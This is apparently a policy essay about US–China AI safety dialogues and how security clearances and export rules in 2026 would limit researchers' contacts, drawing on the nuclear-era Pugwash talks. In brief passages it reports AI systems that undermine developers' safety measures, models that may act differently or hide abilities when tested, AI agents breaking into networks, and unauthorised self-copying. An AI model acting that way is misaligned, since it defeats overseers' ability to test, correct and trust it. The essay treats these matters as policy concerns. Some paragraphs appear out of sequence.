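In Beijing, the signatories wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The test ban only partly supports this claim, since official delegations did most of the technical work. Hinton returned to the comparison in an interview for CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A turning point for Chinese and American AI?"). He said that Washington and Moscow could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country now wants AI to take over. This is a good argument for cooperating to avoid losing control of AI, which would hurt everyone, but a weaker one for cooperating on cyberattacks and military uses, from which each government may hope to gain.

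In Venice in September 2024, the scientists described AI safety as a "global public good". According to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies, adopt a framework for assuring safety, and support research into independent verification. Verification was at an earlier stage than it had been in 1958, when experts were already arguing over how many control posts a test ban needed.

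The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. The participants wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and called for red lines that an international body could verify. They also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the start. As of March 2026, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* listed these four dialogues and none from 2026.

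Unlike Pugwash in its early years, IDAIS takes its conclusions directly to officials. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from AI companies, so it has avoided the sort of trouble Cyrus Eaton's patronage caused Pugwash.

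None of the main proposals deals with American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, the subject on which the two governments disagree most. This probably made it easier to agree on a text.

### Who signed

The organisers list the names and posts of 47 people who signed at least one of the first three statements. The table counts them by what appears to be their main employer.

| Main employer | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 |
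|---|---|---|---|
| University | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| State, state-backed or intergovernmental body | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Non-profit organisation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Former president, or no employer listed | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 33 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Dawn Song of Berkeley also founded a company, and some people have changed jobs since they signed. The state-backed bodies include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. "University" also means something different in China, where Tsinghua belongs to the state.

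Only one of the 47 IDAIS signatories, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, had his main job at a leading Western AI company. If researchers at such companies became government employees with security clearances, IDAIS would lose one past signatory. All four company signatories in Beijing were Chinese, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Every national state body on the list is Chinese or Singaporean.

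IDAIS could therefore survive new clearance rules much as Pugwash did, by relying on professors. But it already shares Pugwash's weakness, because its Western scientists can discuss what a dangerous system might do but know less than company staff about the newest systems. Hinton no longer sees what Google is building, just as many of the older Americans at Pugwash had left secret work in 1945.

### Company staff, a Chinese association and travel limits

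The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. These talks resembled the small private sessions that Leo Szilard wanted, and they depended much more than IDAIS on people who would need clearances.

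In February 2025 several Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event around the AI summit in Paris. It is China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, but it is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff from these organisations had already signed IDAIS statements, so a foreign scientist who approaches the association will often meet the people who signed them.

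Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met. Soviet delegates to Pugwash and the physicist Zhou Peiyuan had similar duties. The limits may help explain why IDAIS met in Shanghai that July, although it had already met once in China before the limits were reported.

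American sanctions have also hindered ordinary scientific contact. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that China's main association of scientific societies turned away from the 2026 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, after the organisers refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of the sanctions. At the first Pugwash meeting, Joseph Rotblat valued scientists' trust in one another's published work, which is harder to build when they cannot publish at the same conferences.

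### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI at their San Francisco summit in November 2023. The talks began with a meeting of specialists, and the two governments have since discussed AI at summits and in trade negotiations.

| Date | Place | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials | First discussion of risks and governance |
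| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold new government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | United States | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | First AI session within the trade consultations |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and a channel for incidents |
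| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Pledge of more cooperation on AI; unwritten understanding on military use |

In Geneva, the Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, according to a Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. CCTV's timeline lists no second round before 2026.

Former American officials argued publicly that summer that new talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The CIA had valued news from the unofficial talks with Soviet scientists in 1967 for much the same reason. Chinese officials could read these arguments too, and could reasonably have suspected that their guests would be collecting intelligence.

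The September session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He led it. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not settle what would count as an incident or what each government would have to report. The White House announced that both leaders had adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

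Accounts of the channel's progress also conflict. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. In November, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, still described it as an idea that the leaders hoped to advance. Rudd gave no details, and the leaders could have agreed on a line of communication without yet opening it.

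The channel is meant for cases like the OpenAI break-ins. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a hotline could help, but asked how one government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A hotline message would be only an assurance, like those Jerome Wiesner heard in Moscow in 1960. To prove that the intrusion was an accident, a government would probably have to hand over records of what its company's system had done, and those records could reveal how the system worked.

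On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Nine days later the leaders met in Shenzhen. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese news report, names seven Americans who accompanied Trump, including Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Xi brought He, the foreign and finance ministers and five other senior officials. None of those named was there as a scientist, whereas Kennedy had Wiesner to explain what a seismic station could detect.

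The most concrete result was an oral understanding. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second phrase might not cover a drone's selection of its own target, which is a military decision but may not start a major operation. The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Unwritten understandings can be disputed later. Arthur Dean and Vasily Kuznetsov could not agree afterwards on what they had said in private about inspection numbers, which are easier to remember than a general principle like the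 one Bessent described.

Even a clear rule might not achieve much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. CCTV, citing CNN, reported that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI tool had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, and that an officer found the mistake just before they acted. A human was involved in both the error and its correction, so the useful safeguard was checking the evidence.

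The promised November exchange had still not taken place when the leaders left Shenzhen. On 21 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue takes the stage") reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th and officials were preparing it through the trade mechanism. As of 24 November, published reports still described it as upcoming and did not say who would attend. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

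### "You don't open it up"

As Xi left Washington in September, Trump explained his limits on sharing AI with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Two days earlier, Xi had told him that each country should develop its strengths and not guard against the other, according to Xinhua's account of the White House talks.

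A country with a technological lead can still have reason to talk to its rival. Eisenhower's scientists saw the American lead in weapons as a reason to stop testing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence gives him more freedom to approve talks, but Chan considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In November, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi wanted to regulate AI for safety, but at the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

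American companies also suspect China of copying their models. In January 2025 OpenAI claimed to have evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. This suspicion complicates even safety talks, because a detailed account of how a model behaves under testing could help a competitor. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

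Chips caused a more immediate dispute. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, interprets the welcome as an attempt to stop the dispute from getting worse.

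The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023, when they first met at Ditchley Park in England. The second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, produced a statement that cited Cold War scientific and governmental coordination as a precedent for cooperation on AI. It proposed red lines for AI systems, including bans on autonomous replication and on helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Further meetings followed in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

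No public evidence shows that he gave anything away. Suspicion about a personal contact did great damage without proof of a leak, as it had with J. Robert Oppenheimer and Wen Ho Lee. The suspicion did not stop the official talks, whereas the accusations in the Cox Report had helped end the laboratory exchange. Bessent said the matter did not come up between the two leaders, and Trump said they had spent little time on Nvidia. Presidents can ignore such a scandal more easily than researchers who need their employer's approval to travel to Shanghai.

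### Whether officials listened to the scientists

The IDAIS organisers report that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing statement. The officials were hosting distinguished foreign guests, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what they did afterwards.

The strongest claim is made for the unofficial talks on AI in national security that the Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua have held since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that these talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva meeting of 2024, but they cite no document or official's testimony in support. They also describe Geneva as focused on military applications, while the Chinese accounts mention technological risks, global governance and economic development. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons is closer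 to the subject of the Brookings talks, but, as with missile defence, the similarity does not show where officials got the idea.

Scientists can reach officials more easily on the Chinese side. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and attended the Shanghai meeting. She has also led the Tsinghua centre that holds talks with Brookings. None of the American signatories lists a post in the US government, and nobody in the series has the access to Trump that Wiesner had to Kennedy.

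Recent events may explain the official talks better than the scientists' statements do. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic released only to a limited group in 2026, apparently changed the Trump administration's thinking about reviewing models before release. The OpenAI break-ins then gave both governments a practical reason to want a channel for communicating about incidents.

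Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods resembles what the scientists asked for in Shanghai, but they wanted governments to make safety tests compulsory. As late as 24 November 2026, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

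## What clearances would change for AI researchers

If a Western government took over a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, employed its researchers directly and required them to hold security clearances, some of them would already know colleagues in Beijing or Shanghai. Their position would be closer to that of Los Alamos staff, who met hardly any Soviet scientists until their government arranged it, than to that of the professors who went to Pugwash.

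By late November 2026 no Western government had done this. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let a group led by the National Security Agency examine their models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticizes the White House for keeping the terms of this review secret. But she notes that participation is voluntary and that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The safety accord that company heads signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. It is 308 words long and calls for the companies to monitor themselves, according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry*.

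Public ownership of AI companies is still only a demand. Ackerman (2026) urged the state to seize them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, arguing that their owners hold a weapon of mass destruction. Five months earlier, the R Street Institute had argued against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for it.

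### The suspension of June 2026

For nineteen days in 2026, the American government decided who could use a frontier model. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two were versions of one model, and Fable 5 had extra safeguards so that the public could use it. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer.

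Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered this bypass minor because other public models could find the same software flaws. This account comes from a company that was losing business, and the government has not published its own. A US official did confirm to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

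The department lifted the controls on 30 June. As Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. The agreement covered only those two models, so the department could impose similar controls on another company's next release.

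The department used export law, and the government neither classified the models nor required clearances. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export law against a particular frontier model. The directive still divided Anthropic's staff much as a clearance requirement would, because a Canadian engineer who had helped to build the model could not lawfully use it, while an American engineer could.

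Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a press report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. It also describes a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the directive, that offers companies help with vetting their staff. The article suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings about an employee to itself and send the company only a recommendation on access. An engineer could then lose access to her own project because of information she would never see, without even the hearing that J. Robert Oppenheimer had. This arrangement would come close to a clearance system without any takeover, though companies would have to agree to it.

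### Travel, contacts and publication

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, sets reporting rules for Americans with clearances, including consultants and contractors as well as government employees. Before a private trip abroad, clearance holders must send their agency an itinerary and normally get its approval, which the agency can refuse if it considers the risk unacceptable. They must report contact with anyone they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation. They must also report contacts with foreigners in which they exchange personal information, but not casual encounters in public.

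A professor with a clearance has little to report after shaking hands with fifty Chinese scientists at a conference, but a good deal if he writes to one of them for years and gets to know her family. Pugwash depended on acquaintances like that.

Clearance holders also sign a secrecy agreement, Standard Form 312, which has no end date. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit their writing for review before publication. The Supreme Court enforced a similar promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). It let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not argue in that case that the book revealed classified information.

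Export rules apply whether or not a researcher has a clearance. Under the Export Administration Regulations, sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner counts as an export, even in conversation. A conversation in the United States counts as an export to the listener's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An employer that wants to share such information with a Chinese engineer must apply for a licence for that one person.

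The export rules don't cover published information or basic research that scientists are free to publish. Research can lose this exemption if the scientists accept limits on publication for national security reasons. A clearance could therefore indirectly bring a researcher's unpublished work under the rules.

A Google DeepMind researcher in London who became a British government employee would come under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act repealed an older rule that made it a crime to disclose any official information. Most public servants now commit an offence only if they make a damaging disclosure about certain subjects, including defence and international relations. Staff of the intelligence services, and others whom a minister formally notifies, can commit an offence by disclosing anything about their intelligence work, even if the disclosure does no damage. A government that nationalised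 an AI lab could notify the lab's researchers if they worked closely enough with the intelligence services.

The National Security Act 2023 also applies to private employees. Disclosing a trade secret without authority for the benefit of a foreign power carries a maximum sentence of 14 years under the Act. The United States has had a comparable law since 1996. A company researcher who secretly gave her employer's training methods to a Chinese state laboratory could already go to prison, even if no government had classified them.

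### Whether AI has an equivalent of Restricted Data

No American or British law makes information about AI secret from the moment it exists. American officials can classify it, but only within the limits of Executive Order 13526 of 2009. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

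This protects a private company's discoveries from classification if the company makes them with its own money and for its own purposes. A takeover would remove most of that protection without any new law, because the company's engineers would then be producing their results for the government. An official would still have to decide to classify each subject, which isn't necessary for Restricted Data. A professor who independently discovered the same training method could still publish it, unlike a physicist who independently worked out a warhead design.

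The Commerce Department came closest to imposing a general control in January 2025, when it added the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models to its export control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule would have regulated only the export of weights, and would not have made the knowledge behind them secret.

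AI work can produce Restricted Data. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. If a tester got a model to work out an undisclosed feature of a warhead, she would arguably have created Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act applies regardless of who or what produces the information. Just Security similarly argues that export rules could apply to the answers a model gives when tested on biological or cyber weapons, even when they do not apply to the model itself.

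### An invitation to Shanghai

To see how these rules differ, suppose the organisers of a safety dialogue invite three Americans to Shanghai for two days of talks on detecting deception by AI systems. One works for a leading developer. Another is a university professor who advises the Defense Department a few days a month as a cleared consultant. The third is a cleared government AI researcher who was a colleague of the company employee until the takeover.

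A company employee asks her manager and the company's lawyers for permission to travel, and she does not need the US government's. The lawyers will worry about trade secrets, export rules and, since June 2026, annoying the Commerce Department, but they can decide within days.

The professor has to send his itinerary to the agency he advises, even though a university pays his salary. If the agency refuses to approve the trip, he can give up the consultancy and go anyway, but he would still have to keep the secrets he had learned.

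The cleared AI researcher may be able to attend as a private person while on leave, with the same kind of approval as the professor. She would probably need her agency's consent before letting the organisers pay for her flight or speaking about her work. If the agency sends her, the trip becomes official business and her hosts will treat her as a representative of her government. If it refuses permission, she can go only if she resigns.

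A professor can easily prepare a talk from his own published research. A company employee needs the company's lawyers to read his slides, but they will approve them quickly if the slides repeat a published paper. For a researcher with a clearance, all her recent work belongs to the government, so officials have to check her slides and may disagree about them. An official who approves a slide will be blamed if it reveals a secret, and gets no reward if the talk goes well.

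Suppose a Chinese professor asks over dinner whether the newest American AI systems behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The company employee knows the answer and repeats what her company has published. The consultant has read a classified assessment and must make sure that nothing in his answer comes from it. The cleared AI researcher ran the tests and can say the least of the three. If she declines to answer, the professor may take that as a yes.

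Donald Brennan avoided this problem in 1962 by discussing missiles with hypothetical speeds. The researcher could similarly describe an imaginary model and ask how an inspector might discover that it was hiding an ability. That conversation would be useful, but the company employee and the consultant could have it too.

On the last afternoon, the organisers circulate a statement that calls for compulsory safety tests. The employee and the professor can sign as individuals if the company does not object. If the researcher signed, she would publicly contradict her own government, which relies on voluntary tests. If she signed with permission, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American policy was changing. William Penney's part in the black box discussions caused similar confusion.

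After the trip, the company employee owes the government no report, though officials may ask to talk to her. The professor reports any contacts that the directive covers and may offer to brief his agency. The cleared AI researcher can expect a full debriefing and must report the dinner question if it looked like an attempt to get secrets. Some of the Chinese participants will also write reports. At the next meeting, everyone may be thinking about how others will report their remarks.

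Returning to China every year could create a different difficulty. Just Security recommends that AI companies borrow from defence export rules, which let firms screen foreign employees for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens. Applied mechanically, these tests would flag a researcher who went to Shanghai each year to build trust. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, not nationality alone. This is fairer to a Chinese engineer who never goes home, but it could count against the people who keep a dialogue going.

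### What each of them could discuss

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort subjects by risk, asking whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They find that research on verification and shared protocols may suit cooperation particularly well.

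Two of the paper's 22 authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the IDAIS meetings, and another is Yoshua Bengio, who helped found them. They presumably hoped to find something that rivals could discuss. But an opponent of cooperation can apply the same four questions, and the paper says it does not try to settle which areas are best or measure the benefits.

The table combines these questions with the present rules. Its entries are judgements about likely cases, because much would depend on an employer's contracts and an agency's decisions.

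| Subject | Company employee | Cleared consultant | Cleared AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her agency approves |
| Incident notices | What the company has disclosed | Public facts | Undisclosed facts, through an official channel |
| Danger thresholds | The company's published limits | Yes, from public sources | The government's agreed position |
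| Verification methods | General methods | General methods, with hypothetical figures | Real systems, in an authorised project |
| Model weights and training methods | Published work only | Published work only | Published work only, if her agency approves |

Only some evaluation methods are safe to discuss. Discussing a published test for deception reveals little that a Chinese laboratory could not read for itself. But a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons contains dangerous questions, and the model's answers could be more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues say that work on such evaluations could leak national security information.

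The researcher's official status would help when an incident occurred. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, a company employee could pass on a press release, while the researcher could be authorised to say within hours which systems were involved and whether they had been stopped. She would not need to describe the model. But she could not release the internal records that might prove the break-in was accidental on her own authority.

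Governments can publish a threshold while keeping their tests for it secret. De Mooy points out that export rules long gave numerical limits for encryption strength, while the government's own methods of assessment stayed classified. American and Chinese scientists could similarly agree on a threshold, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission, without revealing which of their models had come close to it.

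American and Chinese AI researchers would need to mean the same thing by the terms they use. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), bilingual researchers read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on transparency towards users, which both an American government framework and a Chinese safety standard describe as telling people about a system and its outputs.

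This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a glossary like the one the American and Chinese academies published on nuclear terms in 2008. It is weaker evidence that the governments would act together. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the Biden order that provided much of the American material. The team also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and it discussed doubtful cases instead of measuring how often its readers agreed. Still, all three people in the Shanghai example could help with a glossary, because it requires no secrets.

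### What a clearance adds and what it takes away

A clearance gives a researcher facts that nobody else at the table has. This matters more as the government publishes less. The small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models has stopped releasing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An uncleared scientist may soon be unable to learn what American testers know about the most dangerous systems. Officials are also more likely to listen to someone on their own staff, as Jerome Wiesner's career showed.

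Government employment can also give researchers access that private scientists don't get. In 1988 the official American team put a cable beside a Soviet bomb, while private seismologists had to switch off their instruments. If the United States and China ever let each other inspect data centres, the inspectors will probably be government staff, and companies will not let them in without official orders.

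The drawback is that the government can stop a conversation before it begins. A minister who dislikes a proposed dialogue can block it without a ban if officials leave travel requests unanswered until the meeting is over. Permission also does little to protect a researcher if relations get worse. Wen Ho Lee's laboratory had approved the visit to Beijing that investigators asked him about ten years later.

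The citizenship requirement alone would exclude some of the best participants. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that the government may need people with clearances in an AI crisis, and that only US citizens can obtain them. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The share who could not get a clearance is lower, because many immigrants become citizens and some of those who studied abroad were born in America. But those excluded would include Chinese citizens, who can talk to colleagues in Shanghai without an interpreter and may have studied with them. A Chinese-born American could apply, but investigators would ask about relatives in China.

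Company employees can't talk freely now, so a cleared researcher shouldn't be compared with someone who can. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". There are no reports that they had spoken in Shanghai, and the company may have seen the matter differently. But their complaint suggests that safety researchers already worry about what their employers will let them say.

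Researchers who moved to the government would thus exchange company secrecy for government secrecy. A company can decide in an afternoon to share its research if openness suits it, whereas Britain and the United States took 28 months to declassify their fusion research after Igor Kurchatov's lecture. A company usually punishes a careless remark with dismissal or a lawsuit, while someone who discloses classified information may face prosecution.

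University scientists with no clearance could carry on as before. IDAIS could still rely on them, but it could no longer invite people who know how the latest systems work.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Nuclear weapons scientists in each country worked for a single employer, the government, which owned all the secrets. AI secrets are spread across several companies, which guard them from each other as well as from China. A government that took over one of these companies could decide to share its safety methods, much as Washington told Moscow about the locks on its nuclear weapons. The takeover could make some exchanges easier, because the government would have no shareholders to protect. But any companies left private would fear that their own methods might be shared next, and the takeover might just add state secrecy to the secrecy the company already practiced.

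Safety knowledge is also harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. A coded lock prevents an unauthorised launch without making the explosion more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model better behaved but also more useful to its owner. A researcher who explained how to make a system follow instructions reliably would help a rival build a better product, and perhaps a better weapon.

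Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety technology found that sharing complex methods requires long contact between specialists. If the same is true of AI safety, the methods most worth sharing may require the closest contact, in the area where governments most fear helping their rival. Verification is an attractive subject partly because it avoids some of this risk. For example, a method for checking how many chips a data centre uses need not make any model more capable.

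AI also changes much faster than warheads did. The Institute for Law & AI reports that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". By the time a cleared researcher got permission to discuss a system, her former company might already have replaced it. Officials could, however, let scientists discuss older systems after a short delay, because last year's training methods lose much of their value, whereas an old bomb design stays dangerous for decades. Classification offices would then have to review secrets often, which they have rarely been willing to do.

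Test-ban scientists disagreed about how to estimate the yield of a nuclear test from its seismic signal, but both sides had signals to examine. AI researchers have no comparable signal for detecting from abroad that a laboratory has trained a dangerous model.

The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training. De Mooy reports that an earlier US federal rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. She considers such figures useful for deciding which models to examine, but a poor definition of danger. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched three years later with 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below the US threshold. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run with little extra computation.

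This is a more serious problem than the muffled bomb of 1959. A country hiding a test in a cavern would have had to dig an enormous hole, while better algorithms reduce the signal from AI training even when nobody is trying to hide it. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer comparison, because outsiders could not tell what a laboratory was growing without going inside. That comparison suggests that AI scientists' personal assurances, however sincere, would be worth little to the other government, and that access to records and equipment would matter more.

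AI dialogues should have an advantage over Pugwash, because American and Chinese AI researchers have worked together openly for years, whereas weapons physics was already secret when Pugwash began. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more joint AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the Americans' main foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, so the ties are thinner than that ranking suggests. A clearance system would still have to break these ties or make exceptions for them.

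### Ways to keep the channel open

The simplest arrangement is to require fewer people to hold clearances. Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to what an employee can access, with the most rigorous checks for the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Simon (2026) similarly argues that universities should keep basic research open by default and limit safeguards to clearly defined sensitive fields. A nationalised laboratory could apply the same principle and leave some of its safety researchers free to travel.

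Such boundaries would be hard to maintain. A researcher without access to secret files might still come across secrets, because a model inside the laboratory can produce sensitive information for anyone who asks it the right question. Just Security proposes recording employees' questions and the models' responses. Those records would help investigators after a leak, but a researcher in Shanghai still wouldn't know from them what she could safely say.

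The US government could instead keep a panel of cleared consultants in universities, like the professors who went to Pugwash in the 1960s. These consultants could learn enough from officials to ask good questions, and they would still have a job if they lost their clearances. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that federal law does not let temporary experts do work that regular employees already do, so the consultants might never handle the newest models. Their influence would depend on whether the president wanted to hear from them. Chinese officials would also see a panel chosen for its access to the White House as part of the administration.

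Officials could license joint technical work, as they did for the American and Russian weapons laboratories after 1991. Verification would be a sensible place to start. The two sides could build a test installation with ordinary chips and an unimportant model, and see whether each could detect the other's attempts to cheat. One licence should cover the whole project and everyone in it, because separate applications for each foreign participant would take too long.

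Critics would object that such a project gives China months of contact with people who know American secrets. The Cox Report made that charge against the laboratory exchange, and controls on formal meetings never fully resolved the concern. Supporters of verification have reason to worry that a government may license only experiments that do not threaten its own plans. The Reagan administration was accused of doing this when it promoted a method that could not detect secret tests. Participants would therefore have to be free to publish their results even when an experiment failed.

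Alternatively, the government could make its testing centre the regular point of contact, since the centre's staff already examine models from several companies. They could exchange test methods and incident reports with their Chinese counterparts while the developers' researchers stayed at home. But the centre is poorly prepared for this role. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British equivalent receives, and it has had no permanent head since its last director resigned.
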